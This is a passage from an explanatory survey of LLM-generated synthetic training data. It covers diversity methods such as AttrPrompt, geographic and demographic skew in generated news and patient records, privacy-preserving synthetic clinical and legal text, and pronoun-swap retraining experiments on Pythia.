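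A student model with 66 million parameters, trained on reviews generated by the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, classified 84.3 per cent of real IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent after training on 25,000 human-labelled reviews. GPT-2 XL itself, more than twenty times the student's size, reached only 80.6 per cent when classifying the reviews directly. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, a student with 7 million parameters scored 78.4 per cent with synthetic data and 76.3 per cent with about 7,000 human-labelled sentences. The quantity of synthetic data could apparently make up for its lower quality when real data was scarce. The method did much worse on harder tasks. In one reading-comprehension test, students answered 25.5 per cent of questions exactly right after training on synthetic data, compared with 76.3 per cent after training on human data.

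The wording of the prompt strongly affected accuracy. On SST-2, a short label in the style of CTRL's control codes, "Positive Movie Review:", gave 67.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.2 per cent for the full sentence. The short label also produced too few distinct reviews to make a set of 100,000, so ZeroGen used 10,000 for training. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 81.8 to 83.4 per cent when GPT-2 first generated a film title and the program added it to the prompt. The titles made the reviews more varied, and AttrPrompt later extended this idea.

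Making the generated reviews more varied also made more of their labels wrong. When the program always took the most likely token, a classifier trained on real reviews agreed with 99.7 per cent of the labels, but the reviews were so alike that the student reached only 74.4 per cent accuracy. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens reduced the agreement to 84.9 per cent and raised the student's accuracy to 83.7 per cent. However, *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) found that the accuracy of ZeroGen students dropped rapidly after several passes through the data, as they began to fit the wrong labels. Its remedy is to learn a weight for each sample, so that bad ones count for less.

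### How AttrPrompt varies the prompt

In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt instead of the sampling settings to make the generated text more diverse. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then the model behind ChatGPT, to write training data for four topic classification tasks, covering New York Times news, Amazon product reviews, Reddit posts and StackExchange posts. Each task had 23 to 50 classes, compared with two to 14 in earlier work.

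The plain prompt for news gives only the class: "Suppose you are a news writer. Please generate a {topic-class} news in NYT." The attributed prompt, AttrPrompt, adds a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a location. For the class "federal budget", it might specify 30 to 80 words of investigative journalism about defence spending, set in North America.

The researchers drew up these requirements with help from the generator, ChatGPT. They asked it which attributes would make news on a topic more diverse, and picked four. Then they asked it for values, such as ten subtopics for each class and five writing styles, and kept the best candidates. They used fixed defaults for length (two word-count ranges) and location (six continents).

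Some subtopics fit more than one class. An article on how trade tariffs affect manufacturers could belong to "economy" or to "international business", so its label would be doubtful. For each class, the team asked ChatGPT for the five most similar classes, then asked whether each subtopic was also relevant to any of them. They deleted any subtopic that was relevant to a similar class.

The program then drew one value of each attribute at random for every text. Ten subtopics, six locations, five styles and two lengths make 600 combinations per class. A balanced news set of 9,000 texts has about 346 texts per class, so more than half will have a combination that no other text in their class shares. The team fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each dataset and tested it on real texts.

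### Accuracy, vocabulary and cost

| | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 26 | 23 | 45 | 50 |
| Training texts | 9,000 | 15,000 | 26,600 | 27,000 |
| Student accuracy, plain prompt (%) | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Student accuracy, AttrPrompt without the ambiguity filter (%) | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| Student accuracy, AttrPrompt (%) | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
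| Student accuracy, real data (%) | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |
| Distinct words, plain prompt | 20,600 | 11,600 | 19,900 | 13,300 |
| Distinct words, AttrPrompt | 21,400 | 14,000 | 25,400 | 17,800 |
| Distinct words, real data | 70,800 | 44,700 | 50,800 | 52,300 |

AttrPrompt raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points on every task, and the ambiguity filter accounted for 1 to 4 of those points. Real data still gave higher accuracy, by 2.5 points for news and 16 to 21 points for the other three tasks.

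On the news task, AttrPrompt scored slightly higher than real data (82.3 against 81.0) on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The synthetic set had the same number of texts in every class, while the largest class in the real set had 357 times as many articles as the smallest. AttrPrompt's advantage was especially clear for "abortion", the class with the fewest real articles. Adding the AttrPrompt texts to the real ones improved accuracy on all four tasks, by 1.7 to 9.3 points.

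Varied subjects seem to have mattered more than varied vocabulary. With AttrPrompt, the news vocabulary grew by only 4 per cent and stayed below a third of the real one, though text length may explain part of that gap, since the attributed prompts asked for at most 150 words. But the texts did become less alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, two texts from the same news class averaged 0.57 with the plain prompt, 0.47 with AttrPrompt and 0.36 in the real data. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 was no substitute for AttrPrompt, as it improved the plain prompt's accuracy by only about half a point.

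The team also generated datasets with one attribute fixed and the others varying. Student models trained on most of these datasets did worse than those trained on fully random combinations. When the team combined the best single value of each attribute into one prompt, the student did much worse, so AttrPrompt's gains came from mixing values rather than from finding good ones.

Yu and colleagues report that AttrPrompt matched or beat the plain prompt on every task with 5 per cent of the querying budget. For news, that means a few hundred texts instead of 9,000. The full plain-prompt set cost only about $7, so the saving is a few dollars, though the saving would matter for a larger corpus or a more expensive model. The comparison leaves out the time researchers spent choosing the attributes.

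### Does more variety always help?

Later experiments support the link between variety and student performance, but also show that varied generated text can still be unlike real text. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, made seven datasets of 30,000 very short stories, varying the number of seed topics the prompts drew on. They trained models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and measured test loss, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. Loss fell as the stories became more varied, but it stayed higher than with real stories, even when the synthetic set was more varied than the real one.

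Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The generated stories differed from real ones in length, for instance, and the most varied set was also the furthest from the real distribution. Replacing as little as 10 per cent of the real data with generated text made the student worse. Adding generated text to a small real dataset helped in question answering, where the two kinds of text were similar, but not in story completion. Yu and colleagues' students may have been less affected because a classifier only has to tell classes apart, while test loss also rises when a model learns the wrong style.

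*TarGEN* (Gupta, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to recreate eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a language understanding benchmark, without any examples from the benchmark. ChatGPT first generated settings, such as a book review or geopolitical news, then passages or phrases to build on, and then an example to fit a given label. Finally, it rechecked the labels and changed those it judged wrong. Student models trained on these datasets scored about 1 to 3 points higher on the original tests than those trained on the original data. The label check improved one student model's results by 5.9 per cent on average, so variety was not the only reason for the higher scores.

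Newer generators alone have not closed the gap between synthetic and human data. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used recent open models, including Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, to write sentences for a sentiment test with five grades. Student models trained on the synthetic sentences were 38.3 to 43.0 per cent accurate, compared with 58.1 per cent for those trained on human sentences. Near-duplicates were so common that the team often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed.

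Lago and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, from a bare instruction to one with examples chosen for their difficulty. None had a consistent effect on how easily a student model learned the samples. This is not evidence against AttrPrompt, because none of the four prompts drew attributes at random. The result may also not hold for the strongest models of 2026, because the generators had at most 27 billion parameters. The team left out larger models partly because closed models were too expensive.

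Larger generators do not necessarily use a more varied vocabulary. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a lexical diversity score of 89.2 for human text and 79.6 for synthetic text, with no significant difference between small, medium and large models. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), a classifier using four measures of word variety separated model-written texts from human ones with 97 per cent accuracy.

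*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) notes that data from attribute-based prompts is still less diverse than real data. Developers therefore combine attributes with other techniques, such as writing prompts in the voice of different personas. The paper tests prompts that ask for several samples at once.

### Where the news takes place

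The plain prompt for New York Times news does not specify a location. Yu and colleagues classified 68.01 per cent of the texts gpt-3.5-turbo generated from it as North American and 0.69 per cent as African. In a set of 9,000 articles, that is about 6,120 North American articles and 62 African ones. AttrPrompt draws its six locations with equal probability, which gives about 1,500 articles for each.

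These percentages are approximate. The team trained a location classifier on the attributed texts, using the location in each prompt as the label, and then applied it to the plain-prompt texts. They also labelled 100 texts from each set by hand, and the classifier's output matched their labels for 96 per cent of the real articles but only 82 per cent of the plain-prompt texts. Many plain-prompt texts had no clear location, but the classifier had to assign them a continent anyway. The hand labels still leaned strongly towards North America.

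The overall figure also doesn't show differences between classes. In the real articles on tennis, North America appears far more often than Oceania, but in the plain-prompt articles Oceania appears more often. A developer who corrected only the overall share could make the bias worse in some classes.

### Which newspaper, which world?

Whether 62 articles about Africa is too few depends on the reference distribution, and the obvious choice is the newspaper's own articles. Yu and colleagues use pie charts to show that the real articles in their dataset also lean heavily towards North America, but the charts don't give percentages.

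Two other sources allow a rough estimate of Africa's share of New York Times coverage. *The News about Africa* draws on 24,105 of the paper's articles about the continent over ten years. According to beSpacific's *I built an explorer of 25+ years of New York Times coverage*, the paper published about 2.2 million articles in a little over 25 years, or about 880,000 per decade. Africa's share is therefore just under 3 per cent, or roughly 250 articles in a set of 9,000. The true figure could be quite different, because the periods may not match and an article can mention Africa without being set there. If the estimate is even roughly right, the plain prompt produced about a quarter of the newspaper's share, which would be bias amplification. Uniform sampling produces about six times the newspaper's share.

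The newspaper's own split also reflects editorial choices about which events to cover. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with two disaster databases. Europe accounted for 36 per cent of the landslides in the news but less than 8 per cent in either database, while Asia accounted for 32 per cent in the news and more than half in both databases. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. A dataset that matched the newspaper exactly would reproduce these choices.

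Uniform sampling gives Oceania as many articles as Asia, although Oceania has less than 1 per cent of the world's people and Asia has more than half, so it does not restore a true distribution. In van der Linden and colleagues' terms, it replaces a stereotype model with a balanced model rather than a reality model. As with the nurses' biographies, the right choice depends on the dataset's purpose. Equal shares suit a topic classifier, but not a model meant to estimate how much a newspaper writes about each continent.

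Equal shares can also distort the meaning of a class. The real "federal budget" articles that Yu and colleagues print concern Detroit's debts and the US Postal Service. Their examples generated from attributed prompts are set in Germany, Mexico and Japan. The Japanese one describes cuts after a "federal budget proposal" in Tokyo, although Japan has no federal government. This could happen because the program chose the location independently of the class. Gupta and colleagues instead compared the countries, people and nationalities in their synthetic data with those in the original data, and found a similar balance. Matching the original balance avoids such oddities but keeps any skew the original had.

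The accuracy results do not show which split of locations is best, because Yu and colleagues compared random locations with a single fixed one and did not test equal shares against the newspaper's own. They also do not report whether students trained on plain-prompt news made more mistakes on African stories. The 68 per cent figure therefore describes a share of the dataset, and its effect on the student has not been measured.

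### What a list of attributes leaves open

AttrPrompt controls only the attributes that someone lists. If a prompt specifies Africa, the generator still determines which country the story is about, who is quoted and whether the minister is a man or a woman. Even if the program draws "Africa" for 1,500 stories, most of them could be about two or three countries. Adding "country" to the list would fix that but leave the choice of city to the generator.

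Attribute values proposed by a model reflect its associations. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten subtopics per class and, for Amazon reviews, 20 brands and product names per category. If ChatGPT doesn't list a subtopic, articles about it can enter the dataset only by chance. Random sampling then gives every listed value about the same weight, however common it is in reality. The researchers removed weak suggestions, but omissions are harder to notice than bad entries. The ambiguity filter also relied on ChatGPT, so the data depended on which classes it identified as similar.

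A story can have the correct location and still portray the place unfairly. In the hand-labelled sample of attributed texts, the location matched the prompt 96 per cent of the time, but a generator that set every African story in a war or an epidemic would score just as well. The newspaper's own coverage is a limited guide to fair portrayal. *U.S. Media Coverage of Africa*, a thesis on New York Times reporting from 2003 to 2007, found that crisis news was still the main type of coverage, although the mix had moved closer to that for other regions. *The News about Africa*, however, cites an analysis of 282 British and French articles that found no support for the claim that coverage systematically dwells on "tribalism" and "darkness".

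Recent work suggests that models write differently about different places. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, models used a higher proportion of positive words for countries with high human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. In the other, models rated locations on qualities such as likeability from their coordinates and distances to nearby landmarks, and gave higher scores to places in richer countries. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between regions in 100 neutral scenarios and found that the strength of their preferences varied by model, so a developer can't assume that the results of checking one generator apply to another.

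The country's name can change the plot as well as the tone. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, turn short situations involving a robot into formal scenarios. In two cases, one about gender norms and one about power at work, the researchers replaced only the country's name, using other countries or the neutral word "Location". This systematically changed which actions the robot could take, which endings it could reach and how much agency it kept.

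AttrPrompt makes a similar check fairly easy for a news dataset, because the developer knows which attributes were used to generate each text. They can generate pairs of articles with the same class, subtopic, style and length but different locations, then compare how often the articles for each location mention conflict, who speaks in them and how the stories end.

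## Synthetic clinical and legal records

Hospital notes and case files could train useful models, but they contain legally protected details about patients, witnesses and families. Such text is scarce because researchers usually need a data-sharing agreement to see it, and because a model trained on it can later reproduce passages word for word.

Redaction is the older way to protect privacy in clinical and legal records. Software blanks out names, addresses and record numbers, but it misses some. It also leaves quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a job or a description of someone's appearance that together can identify a person. Synthetic text could avoid both problems if a generator learned what a discharge summary or a judgment looks like without repeating details that identify the people in the original records.

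### Hiding real names among invented ones

Zhao and Field (2025) built such a generator in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, using control codes, which CTRL introduced. The code for a real document lists its identifying details, such as "PERSON: Alice Jones, John Smith" and "LOC: New York City". To generate a new document, the program supplies a code in the same format, with names, dates and places drawn at random from fixed lists.

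The invented details also protect any real ones that the de-identification tool misses, a principle called hiding in plain sight. Suppose the tool detects 950 of the 1,000 names in a collection. If it blacks them out, the 50 names still visible are all real. If it replaces them with invented names, a reader sees 1,000 names and has no easy way to tell which 50 are real.

The simpler version of the method prompts the model with three real documents as in-context examples, each preceded by its code, and then an invented code to continue from. A stricter variant also lists the real identifiers in the three examples and blocks their tokens, so that the model cannot generate them. The model can still copy any identifier missing from the list.

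The other version is prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of numerical vectors and leaves the model unchanged. The vectors, equivalent to 20 tokens here, go before the input and act like an instruction. Training uses real documents paired with their codes and adjusts the vectors so that the model generates documents from codes.

Zhao and Field then added a mask that marks each token as private or not, and trained on the sum of three losses. One is the usual penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Another applies only to non-private tokens and keeps the tuned model's probabilities close to the original model's, to preserve the quality of the text. The last applies only to private tokens:

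loss = −log [p_tuned ÷ (p_tuned + p_original)]

Zhao and Field describe this term as making the tuned model diverge from the original on private details. As printed, however, the formula only rewards the tuned model for making those details more probable. If the original model gives a real name a probability of 0.2, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29 as the tuned model's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This may do no harm, because the model can lower the loss by learning to copy names from the code, which contains the real name during training but only invented names at generation time.

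### What leaked, and how good the text was

The legal data came from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a set of European Court of Human Rights cases in which experts marked the personal identifiers. Zhao and Field used 1,014 cases for generation and 127 for testing, with a 1.3-billion-parameter generator. To measure usefulness, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on each synthetic dataset and computed its perplexity (lower is better) on real test cases. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble real ones, with 1 as the best score.

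| Method | Texts with a real identifier (%) | Overlap with source text (ROUGE-L) | Student's perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, no codes | 50.0 | 0.430 | 11.7 | 0.78 |
| Differentially private training | 1.56 | 0.133 | 12.8 | 0.70 |
| Three examples with codes | 3.25 | 0.307 | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| Three examples with codes and blocking | 0.00 | 0.365 | 12.0 | 0.66 |
| Prefix tuning | 3.94 | 0.133 | 10.5 | 0.82 |
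| Prefix tuning with mask | 2.56 | 0.098 | 10.2 | 0.83 |

Differentially private training limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. It leaked identifiers in fewer texts than prefix tuning, so the argument for prefix tuning depends on text quality. Blocking stopped the leaks but left much more wording copied from the examples. The leak rates are not fully comparable, because Zhao and Field counted identifiers from the whole training set for prefix tuning, but counted only those in the three examples for the version that used them.

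Low overlap helps only if the text still resembles a judgment. One printed sample from prefix tuning describes a fatal car crash and mentions no court, although the high MAUVE score suggests that such samples were not typical.

A hospital or court would rarely have expert annotations, so Zhao and Field repeated the test with Presidio, an automatic detection tool. Identifiers then appeared in 0.77 per cent of texts with blocking and 2.84 per cent with masked prefix tuning. For quasi-identifiers, which Presidio often missed, blocking had the higher rate, at 13.2 per cent compared with 7.3 per cent for masked prefix tuning. Masked prefix tuning rewrites more of the text, which gives some protection to details that nobody has marked.

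The clinical data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of more than two million notes from a Boston hospital. Without codes, 22.3 per cent of the generated notes contained a private term. Blocking reduced this to 1.2 per cent and masked prefix tuning to 4.8. But MIMIC-III is already de-identified, and Zhao and Field used its placeholders, such as "Hospital 18", as the private terms. The clinical test therefore measures how often the model copied placeholders, which may differ from how often it would copy a patient's name.

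### Who gets the disease in generated cases

Zhao and Field did not measure social bias. Most of what is known about bias in generated medical text comes from a simpler task, in which a model invents a patient with a given diagnosis. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) established this approach in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They used ten prompts for each of 18 diagnoses and ran each prompt 100 times. Every prompt asked GPT-4 for the patient's demographic details without specifying them. The team then compared the demographics of the 1,000 patients per diagnosis with published US figures.

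GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences in who gets certain diseases. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 966 of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 generated with the disease were Black and 810 were Black women. Among cases with a stated gender, women made up 97 per cent of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96 per cent of those with multiple sclerosis. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. It generally wrote too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

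Later studies used the same design on other models. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, generated 15,000 heart and circulation cases with GPT-4 and 15,000 with GPT-4o. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models against national surveys in China and also examined education, income and insurance.

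| Condition | Group | Model | Real share (%) | Generated share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, US | Men | GPT-4o | 61 | 93 |
| Heart failure, US | Men | GPT-4 | 50 | 90 |
| Hypertension, China | Men | Ernie | 42.4 | 79.2 |
| Hypertension, China | Ethnic minorities | Qwen | 10.3 | 20.2 |
| Hypertension, China | Ethnic minorities | Baichuan | 10.3 | 0 |
| Hepatitis B, China | Highly educated | Qwen | 22.2 | 92.4 |

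Among the Chinese models, Qwen doubled the share of minority patients and Baichuan left them out entirely. Models can also skew age. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each and found no very young or very old people among them, although people often need a doctor at those ages.

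Models that reason before they answer did no better than GPT-4. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 test with 36,000 cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 with GPT-4. In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and chose a patient from that group, without referring to any figures. If a model does this every time, a group with a slightly higher risk can make up nearly all of the patients. Both models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

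Instructions to be fair have had mixed results. Zack and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to consider how common a disease was in each group changed little, while telling it to avoid bias made it write too many female and Black patients for every disease. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that 88 per cent of the patients with cocaine abuse generated by one Gemma 2 model were Black. A warning against stereotypes reduced this to 64 per cent, and switching off an internal feature associated with Black identity reduced it to 46 per cent. They treated a lower share as better rather than aiming for the real-world share, so the resulting dataset may still be inaccurate.

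### What a diagnostic student would learn

The heart attack figures from Krieger and colleagues show how such a skew could affect a diagnosis. Suppose a student model trains on 1,000 heart attack cases and 1,000 cases of another condition with the same symptoms, which affects men and women equally. In real proportions, the heart attack cases would include 390 women. GPT-4o wrote 73. For a new female patient with these symptoms, the student would estimate

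p(heart attack | woman) = 73 ÷ (73 + 500) ≈ 0.13

| Heart attack cases in the training set | Men | Women | Estimate for a man (%) | Estimate for a woman (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real proportions | 610 | 390 | 55 | 44 |
| As GPT-4o wrote them | 927 | 73 | 65 | 13 |
| Sex drawn at random | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The real data would justify a small difference between the sexes. With the generated data, a system with a 30 per cent alert threshold would flag every man with these symptoms but none of the women.

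If GPT-4o also made 927 of the 1,000 patients with the other condition men, the two skews would cancel out and the student would estimate 50 per cent for everyone. But only 146 of the 2,000 cases would then be about women, so the student would have little data for learning any differences in symptoms between the sexes. This is a calculation that none of these studies tested by training a student.

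### Doubt and blame in the notes

The wording of clinical notes can be biased too. Clinicians sometimes write that a patient "claims" or "insists" when they could write "reports", or blame the patient for missing treatment without mentioning that the pharmacy was hard to reach. A generator that imitates real notes is likely to reproduce this language.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, measured how wording that expresses doubt, blame or contempt affects nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The team then inserted up to 21 such phrases without changing any test results or vital signs. One such sentence shifted the models towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's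 stated name, age, gender or race.

Telling a model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding reduced the effect less than giving it more time to reason, and neither removed it. Developers therefore can't assume that a generator will remove bias from its source notes. A dataset could also pass a test that changes only the patient's race and still teach a model trained on it to undertreat people whom clinicians tend to doubt.

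Models can add their own stigma when they reason about a patient. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarises a preprint by Yang, Gu and others, who ran 107 models on 35 clinical tasks and scanned their reasoning for judgemental terms. Such terms appeared in 84 per cent of the 3,745 combinations of model and task, though usually at low rates, averaging 2.35 per cent for reasoning models and 1.70 per cent for others. In about a fifth of the combinations, the model amplified the bias in the original notes. Targeted prompts reduced the rate by up to 92 per cent without making the answers worse, a much better result than Huang and colleagues had with rewriting. This may be because it is easier to stop a model from writing stigmatising words than from reacting to them. Stigma in reasoning matters for synthetic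 data because some recipes, such as the one behind SYNTH, train student models on model-written reasoning.

### Privacy against fairness

A patient's ethnicity, age or job can help identify them, so a developer has reason to remove or randomise these details, but they can also be medically relevant. In Zhao and Field's scheme, the heritage (such as "Nigerian" or "Punjabi"), job or age in an invented code is chosen without regard to the illness or legal dispute in the document.

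Randomising both protects the patient and breaks stereotypes. In the heart attack example, drawing the sex at random puts the estimate for a woman at 50 per cent, much closer to the true 44 than the 13 produced by GPT-4o's own choices. For many tasks, the link between demographics and disease is also irrelevant. A student model looking for evidence of a disease in a patient's history should rely on that history, and Ahsan and Wallace note that a change of race should rarely change a clinical prediction.

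The case for keeping the details is strongest where the real link is strong. Suppose nine in ten patients with a disease are women. With the same comparison group as before, the correct estimates would be 64 per cent for a woman and 17 per cent for a man, and a randomised dataset would again give 50 per cent for both. Ahsan and Wallace warn that forcing a model to give every group the same rate of positive predictions can make it ignore relevant clinical features and create a different bias. Random details can also produce impossible patients, such as a 78-year-old with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. A developer who has deleted race and sex from the records also can't check whether a student model works equally well for each group. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) include that check in *SynthTextEval*, a toolkit for testing synthetic text, because they consider synthetic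 data unfit for protecting privacy if it makes the resulting systems unfair.

Deleting explicit mentions of a patient's group does not fully remove that information either. Only 4.3 per cent of the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace used mentioned race, yet a single internal feature of the larger Gemma 2 model separated Black from white patients with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature responded to words for Black identity, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. A dataset without race labels could therefore still contain the stereotype, but researchers would have no labels with which to measure it.

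De-identification tools protect some groups better than others. Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, inserted names from 16 demographic sets into 100 hospital note templates and ran nine tools on them. On average, the tools detected rare names of white people better than popular names of Asian people. Zhao and Field's lists of invented names could make this worse. All 12 surnames, from Adams to Lewis, are common in English-speaking countries, and in one generated judgment a Professor Skyler Baker brings a case against Turkey. A real Turkish surname that the tool had missed would stand out among them, so hiding in plain sight would work least well for the people whose names the tools miss most. Drawing invented names from many languages would help with both problems.

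Differential privacy doesn't resolve the conflict. It limits the influence of each record, so a pattern that appears in only a few patients' notes, such as one specific to a small group, is easily lost. *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) tested the approach on healthcare and child protection records and found leaks of private information, less useful text and problems with fairness between groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that faithful copying would instead keep any bias in the original records.

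A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by taking the proportions from published statistics and the names from invented lists. For 1,000 heart attack records, the program would request 610 men and 390 women, which preserves the real link between sex and heart attacks without copying anyone's record. The program should assign each patient's sex itself, because GPT-4's output barely changed when it was asked to consider prevalence. This method works less well for small groups, because reliable figures may not exist and a rare combination of illness, ethnicity and place can still identify one person.

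*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests for bias in the wording. A model changes the patient's gender throughout a set of synthetic notes, and other models compare the discharge summaries written from the two versions. The comparing models may share the generator's associations, so a clinician should also read a sample.

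## Does the training text cause the bias? Experiments that swap pronouns

The skews in generated biographies, news stories and patient records resemble patterns in human writing, so the pretraining text is an obvious possible cause. The direct test is to change the text, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. Few researchers can do this with a large model, because it takes the original training data, the order in which it was used and a lot of computing power. The early evidence therefore consists of correlations.

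### Associations in word vectors and in GPT-2

Before large language models, many systems used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of, say, 300 dimensions. An algorithm places the points according to which words occur near each other in a corpus, so words with similar uses end up close together. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested embeddings trained on web text for biases that psychologists had already found in people with the Implicit Association Test. That test infers associations from reaction times.

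Their version for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses similarity between words instead. For a word w, a set A of male words and a set B of female words, it computes

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to "he", "man" and other male words, and 0.22 to the female ones. Its score is the difference, 0.08, which is a slight male association. If "nurse" has 0.18 and 0.33, its score is −0.15. The test checks whether one group of words, such as technical jobs, scores higher than another by more than chance would explain.

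The embeddings reproduced a wide range of the human biases. For example, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that male words such as "father" and "brother" were more closely associated with science than female words were. In a Princeton CITP blog post about the work, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan argued that AI trained on human language will inevitably absorb its biases.

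Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, studied bias in generated text rather than in single words. They had GPT-2 complete sentences that mentioned different demographic groups, and people annotated the results for sentiment and regard, which is how favourably a text presents the group. The two can differ, as in "She was thrilled to get out of prison", which is cheerful but does not present her favourably. Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to score regard automatically, and found that GPT-2's completions were biased.

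These results are consistent with models picking up bias from their training text, but they can't establish it. Sentences that link "nurse" with "she" also tend to contain women's names and words such as "caring", and a model could learn the association from any of these. Comparing models trained on different corpora doesn't help much, since the corpora differ in many other ways. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) came closer to identifying causes, with a method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources in the training data.

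### Retraining Pythia with "she" for "he"

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of 16 models designed for experiments on training. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The team trained them on public text in a known order and published 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved at different points in training. Researchers can load a checkpoint, edit the text that comes next and continue training with everything else unchanged.

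For the gender experiment, the team replaced the masculine pronouns in the last 21 billion training tokens, or 7 per cent, with feminine ones. They then repeated that part of training for the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried editing the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 per cent. Repeating only the end of training made the experiment practical. The 6.9-billion model needed 33,500 GPU-hours for its full training, so the last 7 per cent would take about 2,300.

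The edit changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones but not the reverse, so it almost entirely removed "he" rather than balancing the genders. It left nouns unchanged, so the edited text could include sentences such as "The father lost her keys."

The team measured the effect with two tests. One used WinoBias, a set of sentences about two people with different occupations, which the team turned into multiple-choice questions. For example, given "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were," the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The sentence doesn't reveal the librarian's gender, and the stereotyped answer is "her". A model that always gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability scores 1, and random answers score 0.5.

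CrowS-Pairs compares a model's perplexity on two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. A simple pair would be "The librarian found her glasses" and "The librarian found his glasses". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50 per cent is neutral. Biderman and colleagues kept only the pairs about gender and used a revised English version of the dataset, because other researchers had questioned the validity of the original.

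Training on the edited text reduced bias on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell most in the larger models, though they were more biased to begin with. Results on LAMBADA, a general test of predicting words in a passage, hardly changed, so the lower bias scores don't simply reflect a loss of language ability.

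The original and edited text differed only in their pronouns, so the experiment is good evidence that pronouns in the training data affect the measured bias. It is less clear why model size matters. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn correlations in their text more thoroughly, and so are more biased on CrowS-Pairs and respond more to the edit. For WinoBias, however, they suggest that greater capacity makes a model less stereotyped.

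The tests have weaknesses too. If "her" is the stereotyped answer to half of the WinoBias questions, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 and look unbiased. This could plausibly happen after training on 21 billion tokens with hardly any "he", but it would not explain a score below 0.5. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the team left open whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

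### A smaller edit in OLMo 2

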